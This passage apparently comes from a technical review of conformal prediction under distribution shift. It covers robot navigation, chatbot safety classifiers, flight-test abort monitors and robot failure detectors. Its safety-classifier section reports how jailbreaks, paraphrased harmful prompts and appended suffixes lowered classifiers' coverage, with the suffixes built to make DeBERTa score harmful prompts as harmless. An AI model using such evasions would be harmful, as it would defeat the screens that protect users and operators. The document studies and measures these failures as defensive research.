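Dixit and colleagues attribute the missing paths to sudden changes in the size of the circles when the step size is too large. The radius was also computed from only the last 30 observations, so at these error rates it was close to the largest recent error, which a single bad forecast can change. Dixit and colleagues suggest a backup controller that takes over when there is no path. A missing path is a more direct alarm than the radius, since a large circle on the far side of the street does not affect the robot's path.

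*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) takes that last point further and leaves out the prediction sets. The method adjusts the robot's caution according to how its decisions turn out. In the navigation example, the planner weighs progress towards the goal against distance from the forecast positions of pedestrians. The weight on distance rises whenever the robot is less than 2 metres from the nearest person and falls otherwise. A wrong forecast about someone on the far side of the square has no effect on the weight unless it brings the robot within 2 metres of somebody.

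The proof adds up the updates, as for ACI, and bounds the average loss over a long run for any sequence of events. It needs the extra assumption that some cautious setting keeps the average loss within the target after a limited number of steps, whatever happens. Prediction sets always have such a setting, because they can include every answer, but a robot may not. Lekeufack and colleagues observed that pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) makes the same assumption in a version for several agents that plan separately.

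They tested the method on one crowded scene from a collection of drone videos. The table gives selected results; the step sizes for the two methods are on different scales.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on distance | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.06 m | Yes |
| Circles with ACI, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.77 m | Yes |
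| Adjusted weight, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.30 m | Yes |
| Adjusted weight, step size 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.79 m | No |
| Adjusted weight, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.60 m | No |
| Fixed high weight on distance | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.29 m | No |

The robot reached its goal about 30% sooner with the adjusted weight than with the circles. With ACI, one wrong forecast enlarged the circles around everyone, and the robot often stood still because it had nowhere to go.

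The guarantee concerns the average distance, which should be at least 2 metres. Every planner in the table met that target, so the guarantee does not explain why the adjusted weight was safer. The planner that ignored people had an average of 4.06 metres and still ran into someone. Like an average hit rate, average distance is a poor measure of safety, because long stretches far from anyone can offset a collision. The method suits problems where the average matters. In the paper's simulated factory, it adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept the robot's share of failed grasps at the 5% limit.

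### Pedestrians who react to the robot

Simulations that use recorded pedestrians don't show how real people step aside for a robot. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't change how people walk, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives cautiously. If the assumption is false, the robot's movements make the planner's calibration unreliable, as with the warehouse robot whose recordings were made while a person steered it.

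In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) respond by recalibrating in rounds. They run the planner, record how the others move, compute a new radius, shift the old radius most of the way towards it, and repeat until the radius stops changing. In simulation, they compared this with calibrating once on the same total number of recordings. The target miss rate was 15% with two agents and 10% with three. They counted a run as successful if it reached the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

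| Agents and method | Positions outside their circles | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no circles | n/a | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated with a retrained forecaster | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, no circles | n/a | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
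| Three, recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated with a retrained forecaster | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration made the circles far too large in a test with two agents, where the robot sometimes got stuck, and far too small in a test with three agents, all of which used circles. The other agents' movements may explain the difference. Once the robot used circles, the other agent in the two-agent test strayed less from its straight route than before (0.08 against 0.12), so it was probably easier to forecast. In the three-agent test, the others strayed three times as far as before (0.72 against 0.23). Because the error can go in either direction, an engineer can't correct for the robot's influence simply by adding a margin.

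Even when 40% of positions were outside their circles, only 2.3% of runs had a collision. A miss can cause a collision only if the robot is close and the error is toward the robot, so coverage can be a much stricter requirement than safety.

Recalibration has a guarantee only once the radius has settled. The radius is certain to settle if any change in it always leads to a smaller change in the next calibrated radius. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds with three agents and no retraining, the radius began to change again. Their procedure also starts with a radius of zero, so the first recordings come from a planner that collides in over a third of runs, which is acceptable only in simulation.

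Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start from a radius large enough to be safe and shrink it over repeated rounds, with a guarantee for every round. They assume a known limit on how far people's paths can change when the robot's plan changes. The new radius must cover the errors observed under the old plan plus the largest change that the new plan could cause. Because the new plan depends on the new radius, that radius appears on both sides of this condition, and we can solve for it. Let r be the old radius, q the radius calibrated on the latest round, and κ the limit on how much the errors can change per unit of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

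In a test with six simulated drones, the radius r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five rounds it was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above the 90% target throughout. The radius settled, but the proof that it does so requires κ below 1/3 and therefore doesn't cover this test.

In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the forecaster ignored this reaction. The corrected radius settled near 0.78 and kept coverage at the 90% target. Without the correction, calibrating once gave a radius of 0.54 and coverage close to zero, because nearly every pedestrian moved further than that from the forecast. Recalibrating every round also gave coverage near zero at first, but coverage recovered as the radius settled.

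The method's weak point is its assumed limit on how much people react to the car. A slight change in the car's speed can decide whether a pedestrian at a kerb crosses or waits. Those two paths are metres apart, so a limit that allows for both would have to be very large, which would keep the radius large too. The method also fixes the car's plan for a whole run and needs many runs of the same situation in each round (1,000 in the car test). This is feasible at one crossing that a shuttle passes every day, but not for a robot that uses each street only once.

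## Safety classifiers for language models after their inputs change

A company that screens messages to its chatbot usually does so with a safety classifier, a model that reads a text and outputs the probability that it is harmful. The prediction set for a text can contain "harmless", "harmful", both labels or neither, and a natural rule sends the text to a person unless the set contains exactly one label. When users change how they write, the company needs to repair the threshold that determines these sets. ACI corrects the threshold after each miss, which a robot can do because it sees within a second where each pedestrian went. The company may wait days or weeks before anyone checks whether a message was harmful, so it needs a method that works without new labels. Entropy scaling, as in ECP, is one such method but has no coverage guarantee, while reweighting the calibration cases has one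 under strict conditions.

### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration case a weight w(x), which is the probability of its input under the new data divided by its probability under the old data. Suppose a third of the old messages mixed two languages, and two thirds of the new ones do. Each mixed message then gets a weight of 2, and each single-language message gets 0.5.

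The ordinary rank argument needs only one change. Suppose someone shows you the n calibration cases together with the new case, without revealing which is which. Under exchangeability, each of the n+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. After a covariate shift, the chance that a case is the new one is proportional to its weight. The threshold for a new input x is therefore the smallest calibration score s that satisfies

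(sum of w over calibration cases with score at most s) ≥ (1−α) × (sum of w over all calibration cases + w(x)).

If no score satisfies this, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. If all weights equal 1, the formula gives the ordinary threshold.

The table shows nine invented calibration messages, sorted by score, with α = 0.2.

| Score | Message | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
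| 0.02 | one language | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | one language | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.08 | one language | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | one language | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | mixed | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.20 | one language | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.45 | one language | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | mixed | 2 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | mixed | 2 | 9.0 |

The ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.4. For a new mixed message, the running total must reach 0.8 × (9 + 2) = 8.8, which happens only at a score of 0.90, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.1. If the classifier gives the message a 25% chance of being harmful, the ordinary set contains only "harmless", while the weighted set contains both labels and the message goes to a person. A message with a weight of 3 would need a running total of 9.6, but the nine cases' weights total only 9, so its set would contain both labels whatever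 the classifier's output.

Uneven weights make the threshold depend on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as (Σw)²/Σw². Here that is 9²/(6 × 0.25 + 3 × 4) = 81/13.5 = 6, so the threshold from these nine messages is about as stable as one from six unweighted messages.

The coverage guarantee holds if the relation between input and answer stays the same, if the weights are right, and if every new input could also have occurred in the old data. In practice the weights are unknown, but unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate them. Tibshirani and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1−p), and the constant factor cancels out of the formula.

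Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They created a shift by sampling some kinds of measurement more often than others, so they knew the true weights. At a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. With weights, coverage varied more between random splits of the data than it did without a shift. They attributed this to the smaller effective sample, because unweighted calibration on that many cases varied by the same amount.

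A random forest, one of the two models they used to estimate the weights in this test, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input was new, which makes the input's weight infinite. They had to limit the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This problem, which foreshadows later trouble, arose with only five numbers per input.

### Detecting a change in the scores

A safety classifier turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, before it computes a probability. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests, on four classifiers, whether a monitor can detect that the texts have changed and whether reweighting then restores coverage. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small networks that Leong trained further on labelled prompts, and their embeddings have 768 numbers. Llama Guard 3 and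 ShieldGemma are language models with eight and nine billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 and 3,584 numbers, respectively.

Each test stream held 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of one new kind. The five kinds included harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased, prompts in a mixture of languages, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's rules) from public collections. The monitor kept the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference and compared the latest 100 or 200 with them, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that lie below any given value. For example, if 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the latest ones are below 0.3, the statistic is at least 0.35. Leong set the alarm level from 50 streams in which nothing changed.

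A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. This happened in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). Every stream with a change eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 texts after the change. These figures come from a corrected version of the preprint, for which Leong fixed two errors in the detectors' code and reran everything.

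False alarms would probably be more frequent in real use. When Leong fed DeBERTa harmless text from several sources, such as code, conversations and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on this mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

The test also made detection easier than it looks, because the streams switched from harmless texts to mostly harmful ones. Even a classifier that worked perfectly would raise its scores after the switch and set off the alarm. A classifier that scored every harmful text like a harmless one would miss them all without setting off the alarm, because its scores wouldn't change. Leong's results show a milder version of this problem. Among the cases with coverage figures, the two that lost the most coverage, paraphrased prompts with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, also had the longest delays (70 and 86 texts).

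### What reweighting recovered

Leong then calibrated each classifier at a 90% target on 300 texts and measured coverage on 200 texts of a new kind. Before the change, coverage was between 88% and 92%. Each cell in the table gives coverage after the change, first with the old threshold and then with the weighted one. The suffixes in the last column are strings that a program appended to harmful prompts to make DeBERTa score them as harmless.

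| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrased prompts | Prompts with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83%, 99% | 40%, 79% | 59%, 61% |
| Text-Moderation | 79%, 81% | 37%, 37% | 90%, 90% |
| Llama Guard | 54%, 56% | 18%, 19% | 63%, 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69%, 77% | 19%, 20% | 47%, 53% |

Weighting recovered 39 points for DeBERTa on paraphrases and little or nothing for most of the other combinations.

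These figures are hard to translate into safety. All the calibration texts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the calibration set held no information about how harmful texts score. Weighting could improve coverage only by raising the threshold until "harmful" entered the set, often next to "harmless". That sends more texts to a person without making the classifier better at recognising harmful ones. Misses also differ in their consequences. If the set for a harmful text is empty, the text goes to a person under Leong's rule, but if the set contains only "harmless", the text gets through. Leong did not measure set sizes, so nobody knows how many harmful texts got through, or how many more texts people had to read after reweighting.

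### Why the weights collapsed

The weights come from a model trained to distinguish old texts from new ones, and with long embeddings it separates them too well. A flat boundary can perfectly separate any 500 points in general position in 768 dimensions into two groups, even if the groups are random. The model then gives each calibration text a probability of almost 0 of being new, so each weight is almost 0 too.

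Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, and for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma nearly all of them ended up at 0.1. Because the weights were nearly equal, weighting had almost no effect on these classifiers, even though their effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, normally a healthy sign. The effective sample size was only 46 for DeBERTa on paraphrases, where weighting worked best.

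Some of the small gains in the table are an artefact of Leong giving the new text a weight of 1 instead of estimating its weight. When every calibration weight is 0.1, the running total must reach 0.9 × (30 + 1) = 27.9 out of 30, which puts the threshold at the 93% point of the calibration scores instead of the 90% point. Coverage rises slightly, although the weights contain no information about the shift.

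In a control experiment, Leong randomly split harmless texts into pretend-old and pretend-new groups and found that collapse can begin without any shift. For Text-Moderation, the model trained to tell the groups apart was right on 94% of its training texts but did no better than chance on others, and 30% of the weights fell to the floor. DeBERTa's weights stayed almost even in the same test, although its embeddings are just as long, so embedding length alone doesn't determine whether collapse begins.

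Leong compressed each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The old and new texts then overlapped enough for the weights to differ. On jailbreaks, coverage rose from 54% with the old threshold to 88.5% for Llama Guard, and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong tested recovery after compression only on jailbreaks.

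The repaired thresholds are also imprecise. Llama Guard's effective sample size after compression was about 20, and the coverage of a threshold set from 20 ordinary cases varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

Compression can't help if the old and new texts really don't overlap. If a kind of message never occurred in the old data, there are no calibration cases to weight, and the correct weighted prediction set contains every label. This is safe, but a person then reads every such message.

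### When the meaning of "harmful" changes

Weights depend only on the inputs, so they can't correct for a change in the right answer to a given input. Suppose the company decides that advice on drug doses now counts as harmful. If such messages make up 4% of its traffic and the classifier gives each one a 99% chance of being harmless, overall coverage falls by up to 4 points while every weight stays at 1.

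Reweighting can also handle a change in the mix of labels if the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas showed in 2021 how to weight cases by label for this. The method would suit a rise in the share of harmful messages if the calibration set contained some, but Leong's did not.

### Less weight for older cases

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't try to estimate the shift. They fix the weights in advance, between 0 and 1, and calculate how much coverage any shift can cost. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this fixed-weight conformal prediction. The new case always gets a weight of 1, and the bound is

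coverage ≥ 1 − α − (Σ wᵢdᵢ)/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the list of scores before and after swapping calibration case i with the new case. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the weights do not reduce coverage. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Because dᵢ depends only on the scores, a change in features that the model ignores does no harm.

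The bound is most useful when data drift slowly. Suppose the data distribution changes by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance with each new case. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, coverage can fall by up to 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, coverage falls by at most 2 points. This weighting reduces precision, because the effective sample size can't exceed about 199, however long the record is. If the distribution changed abruptly once, k cases ago, the same weights limit the fall in coverage to 0.99^k, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

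Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a 90% coverage target. They used full conformal prediction, not the split version.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Less weight for older cases | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Less weight for older cases, also when fitting the model | 89.3% | 0.527 |

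Fitting the model mainly to recent data made the intervals narrower than the original ones and improved coverage. When the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, all three methods had about 90% coverage.

The bound holds without any assumption about the data, but it depends on distances that nobody knows. The user has to assume that drift is slow and choose the weights accordingly. Setting every weight to 0 would eliminate the possible loss of coverage, but only because each set would then contain every answer.

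A safety classifier may also lack the recent labelled cases needed to discount old ones. Suppose the source drifts by 0.00001 per message. If labels arrive at once, the loss is at most 0.2 points. If the newest labelled message is 10,000 messages old, the loss could reach about 20 points by the same calculation, and no choice of weights can remove the part caused by the delay.

### Sets large enough for a stated shift

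A company without recent labels can decide in advance how much change it wants to withstand and enlarge every prediction set to match. Maxime Cauchois and co-authors did this in 2020 for all new distributions within a chosen f-divergence of the calibration data. An f-divergence measures how much the ratio of new to old probabilities differs from 1. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) that this excludes any input that was impossible under the old data, such as a sensor reading slightly different from every recorded value.

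Aolaritei and colleagues use two parameters to measure how far the data have shifted. Every case may move by a small amount ε, and a share ρ of the cases may then change into anything. For a safety classifier, ε could stand for typing errors and small changes of wording, and ρ for new kinds of messages. They prove that such a shift in texts and labels produces a shift of the same type in the scores, so one can work with a single number per case instead of the thousands in an embedding.

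Suppose α = 0.1, no small change of wording can move a score by more than 0.02, and at most 5% of messages are replaced by messages of a new kind. The threshold is then the 95th percentile of the old scores plus 0.02. At least 95% of the old messages scored below that percentile, so they stay below the threshold after a small change of wording. Even if all the replaced messages come from this 95% and the prediction sets for their replacements all miss the true label, coverage is still at least 90%.

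If ρ, the share of messages that can change arbitrarily, reaches α, the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label. At a 90% target, the method can therefore protect only when fewer than one message in ten changes arbitrarily. Paraphrasing the prompts in Leong's test lowered the classifiers' coverage by 51 to 73 points, which a ρ below 0.1 could not explain without a large ε.

The company must also choose ε and ρ without future labels. If the real shift is larger than they allow for, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is smaller, people read more messages than necessary. The sets are larger from the first day, even if nothing has changed, so their size does not indicate when a shift occurs.

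### One pandemic and eight prediction tasks

Both bounds limit the worst loss for a given amount of shift, but the actual loss can be anywhere below that and depends on the model. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compares eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, on the same supply-chain records. For each task, Lee trained decision-tree models on records from before February 2020, calibrated APS sets at a 90% target on half of the records from February to July, and tested them on later records. The figures are averages over 50 training runs. The last column gives the most important input's share of the model's total feature importance.

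| Task | Possible labels | Coverage, February–July | Coverage after July | Top input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
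| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Coverage fell by 77 points for payment terms and by 0.1 for the sales office, although the pandemic and the period were the same for both. Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their signal strength was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. Engineers can use these tests, like Leong's alarm, to detect that the data have changed but not to judge whether the prediction sets are still usable.

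Lee found that in the tasks that failed badly, the models became confidently wrong and their prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed. Anyone who treated small sets as a sign of safety would have been misled into trusting these models more than before.

The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on the sales document number. Only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and the test records, so almost all the later values were new to the models. Reweighting would also fail, because few old cases resemble the new ones. The sales office model relied on the selling organisation, which changed much less.

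Lee proposes checking the top input's share before deployment and treating a model above 40% as at risk. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. But the 40% limit came from the eight tasks in the table, and the sales office exceeds it without losing any coverage. The check also worked poorly for random forests and neural networks, so it probably wouldn't help with safety classifiers.

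Once true labels were available, ACI raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 points. For the sales group, its sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 labels. Quarterly retraining raised coverage by 19 points for the shipping condition, in a single run, and by 2 points for the sales group.

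## Warnings before failure in flight tests and robot manipulation

Set size gave no warning in Lee's worst tasks, and the coverage guarantee doesn't limit how often an alarm misses an error. An engineer with records of past runs can instead calibrate the alarm itself by comparing the current run with runs that failed or with runs that succeeded.

### One score, two reference groups

The comparison uses conformal p-values. Given n reference scores and a new score, let m be the number of reference scores that are at least as unusual as the new one. The conformal p-value is

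p = (1 + m)/(n + 1).

If the new case is exchangeable with the reference cases, then p ≤ α with probability at most α, by the same rank argument as for prediction sets.

Suppose a detector gives each robot run a risk score between 0 and 1. Nine recorded runs that failed scored 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.93. Nine that succeeded scored 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.58. A new run scores 0.50. (The numbers are invented.)

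Low scores are unusual for failures, and high scores are unusual for successes. Two of the nine failures scored 0.50 or less, so the p-value among failures is 3/10. One of the nine successes scored 0.50 or more, so the p-value among successes is 2/10. At α = 0.1, these two comparisons give different alarms.

| Reference runs | Alarm rule | Risk scores that trigger it | Guarantee | Errors of the other kind in the records |
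|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine failures | p above 0.1 | 0.35 or more | Misses at most 10% of failures | Interrupts 2 of 9 successes |
| Nine successes | p at most 0.1 | Above 0.58 | Interrupts at most 10% of successes | Misses 3 of 9 failures |

The new run sets off the alarm calibrated on failures but not the one calibrated on successes, although both use the same detector and α. Each rule bounds one kind of error however poor the detector is, but its rate of the other kind depends on how well the score separates failures from successes.

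A team with both kinds of records can apply both rules. Runs that score between 0.35 and 0.58 then get a prediction set containing both "failure" and "success", and a person has to decide. Because the team applies both rules to every run, it doesn't need to know a new run's group in advance, as it would with separate thresholds for groups of inputs.

### A warning system built on a few dozen failures

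The miss-rate guarantee for robot warnings comes from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's main example, a forecasting model predicts where nearby cars will be, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one. The system ranks this distance among those it predicted in recorded situations that became dangerous.

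A new failure always has a 1/(n+1) chance of looking less alarming than all n recorded failures. A target miss rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 recorded failures, and Luo and colleagues found about 30 enough in practice. They also prove that a system that uses only the ranks of the scores and has a miss rate of at most α must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (n+1)α of safe cases. With 50 failures and a 1% target, that is 49%, so the system can meet the target only by sounding the alarm at random about half the time.

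Thirty failures is very little evidence by ordinary statistical standards. A fixed alarm that misses 5% of failures would still catch 30 in a row with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so a perfect record on 30 failures doesn't show that the miss rate is below 5%. The conformal guarantee needs less data because it is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the calibration sets a team might collect. About one team in five calibrating on 30 failures would get a threshold that misses more than 5% of later failures.

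On recorded drives with 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration, the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target, and false alarms were well below 1%. In a second test, the system predicted whether a robot gripper would drop an object. At α = 0.05, it missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. At α = 0.1, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. With a random number in place of the score, the miss rate still met its bound, but the system raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of good grasps.

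The miss bound doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a team can collect failures deliberately. However, the share of alarms that are correct changes with the failure rate. If half of all grasps fail, about 90% of the gripper system's alarms at α = 0.05 are correct. If one grasp in a hundred fails, the system raises 95 correct alarms and 1,089 false ones in 10,000 grasps. An operator who sees one real failure in about every 12 alarms may soon stop reacting to them.

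### A pilot's warning a quarter of a second ahead

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to better measure the behaviour of aircraft that engineers understand only roughly. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that tells the pilot when to abort. They studied the rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies rudder in one direction for a second, then in the other for a second. A run becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds earlier.

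The flight-test study used simulations of a simple aircraft model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. Each run used values for the aircraft's unknown parameters drawn at random from a known range, and the simulations continued until there were 50 unsafe runs.

1. Take the last three readings, 0.05 seconds apart, of six quantities: sideslip angle, roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration, and the positions of the ailerons and rudder.
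2. Predict the same six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead with a linear formula fitted to safe runs.
3. Compute the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest one from an unsafe run, and subtract the squared distance to the nearest one from a safe run. A low score means that the aircraft seems close to failure.
4. Compute the p-value of this score among the 50 unsafe runs and show it to the pilot, who aborts if it exceeds α.

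For α = 0.1, the alarm sounds when the score is at or below the 46th smallest of the 50 reference scores. The p-value stayed at its minimum throughout one safe run, while in an unsafe run it peaked about 0.25 seconds before the limit.

The monitor uses the same 50 unsafe runs to compute distances and to set the threshold, which would normally break the guarantee. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study that the method comes from, proves that the guarantee still holds for nearest-neighbour scores. The monitor scores each recorded failure by its distance to the nearest other failure. Full conformal prediction would add the new case to the collection before computing these distances. An extra case can shorten a failure's nearest-neighbour distance but never lengthen it, so the full conformal threshold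 is never higher than the precomputed one. The precomputed threshold therefore sounds the alarm at least as often, and the miss rate stays at or below α. With 50 failures and no tied distances, the miss rate is also at most 4 percentage points below α on average.

A monitor that checks the aircraft many times during a run needs no correction for the repeated checks to keep the probability of a miss at or below α. If it gives no warning during the whole run, it also gave none 0.25 seconds before failure, and the probability of that is at most α. Repeated checks do make a false alarm more likely, because each check during a safe run is another opportunity for one.

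Feldman and colleagues built the flight monitor from ten different sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 trajectories. They report the results as curves, without exact rates. The average miss rate stayed below the target for every α, and the monitor raised no alarm on most safe runs over most of the range of α. It did better than versions that skipped the prediction or used only the current sideways acceleration. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, raised fewer false alarms. This is expected because the limit is on that quantity, while the nearest-neighbour score is meant for limits that are harder to write down.

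With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the monitor can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. The warning time was chosen rather than measured. A quarter of a second leaves little time to move the controls, because a person takes roughly that long to react to a light. The simulation did not include a pilot reacting to the alarm.

A 10% miss rate means that the monitor fails for up to 10% of the unsafe aircraft in the simulated range of parameters. Only these parameters vary randomly in the simulation, so the same aircraft flying the same manoeuvre always follows the same trajectory. If the monitor misses the danger for a pilot's aircraft, it will therefore miss it on every attempt at that manoeuvre. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real parameters fall outside the simulated range.

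### A threshold that follows the task

Robots that handle objects increasingly use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These robots often fail, for example by dropping an object or getting stuck. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute a failure score between 0 and 1 at each step from the model's internal activity.

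Each training run is labeled only as a success or a failure, although most steps of a failed run are normal. An earlier detector, *SAFE* (2025), labels every step of a failed run "failure". Park and colleagues instead train their detector to make the highest score in a failed run higher than the highest score in a successful one. They also train it to make the average score after the sharpest jump in a failed run higher than the average before it.

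Scores naturally rise and fall during a task, so a constant alarm threshold would be too strict at some moments and too loose at others. The threshold therefore varies with time and is set using only successful runs.

1. With 30% of the successful calibration runs, compute the average score at each step and a typical spread around it, leaving out outlying runs.
2. For each of the other 70%, find the step where the score rises furthest above the average, measured in units of the spread, and record that height.
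3. Let h be the 1 − α quantile of these heights.
4. In use, sound the alarm when the score at any step reaches the average plus h times the spread.

If h is 2, the threshold is 0.2 at the start of a task, where the average is 0.1 and the spread is 0.05. It rises to 0.5 during a delicate grasp, where the average is 0.2 and the spread is 0.15. Because each run contributes only its worst step, as in KnowNo, the guarantee covers the whole run, so at most a share α of successful runs will trigger an alarm at any step. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

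Park and colleagues measure results by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger the alarm and the share of successes that don't. A random alarm scores 50%. The table gives percentages averaged over α = 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The older detector is the version of *SAFE* that did better in most tests, and "unseen" means tasks not used in training or calibration.

| Robot model and tasks | New detector, seen tasks | New detector, unseen tasks | Older detector, seen tasks | Older detector, unseen tasks |
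|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 85.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |
| π0, same tasks | 88.5 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 80.1 |
| π0.5, another simulation | 85.6 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 64.1 |
| π0.5, real arm, moving cubes | 96.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 | 79.7 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 96.8 | 97.2 | 78.4 | 87.8 |

For π0 on unseen tasks, the varying threshold gave 89.2%, compared with 70.7% for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 70.3% for a constant conformal threshold. For OpenVLA, the constant conformal threshold did as well as the varying one.

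When the new detector caught a failure in the household simulations, its alarm came on average 2 to 8% of the run's length before the failure began. A language model, GPT-5.2, marked where each failure began, and four human raters agreed with 91% of a sample of its marks. The detector takes a thousandth of a second per check, compared with 2.3 seconds for a general vision-language model that monitors the video.

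For seen tasks on the real arm, each calibration set had at most 12 runs, so about eight determined h. Eight runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/9, or 11%. At α = 0.15, the threshold depends on the most extreme of the eight. The true false-alarm rate then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

### Tasks that calibration never saw

A robot that follows open-ended instructions will constantly meet new tasks, and successful runs on those tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. *SAFE* acknowledges that its false-alarm rate may therefore differ from the target, but keeps the method as a principled way to set a threshold. Park and colleagues say exchangeability holds "approximately" because successful runs had similar scores on seen and unseen tasks. A newer detector, *FailureSpot* (2026), continues the practice by calibrating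 on successful runs from three tasks and testing on seven others.

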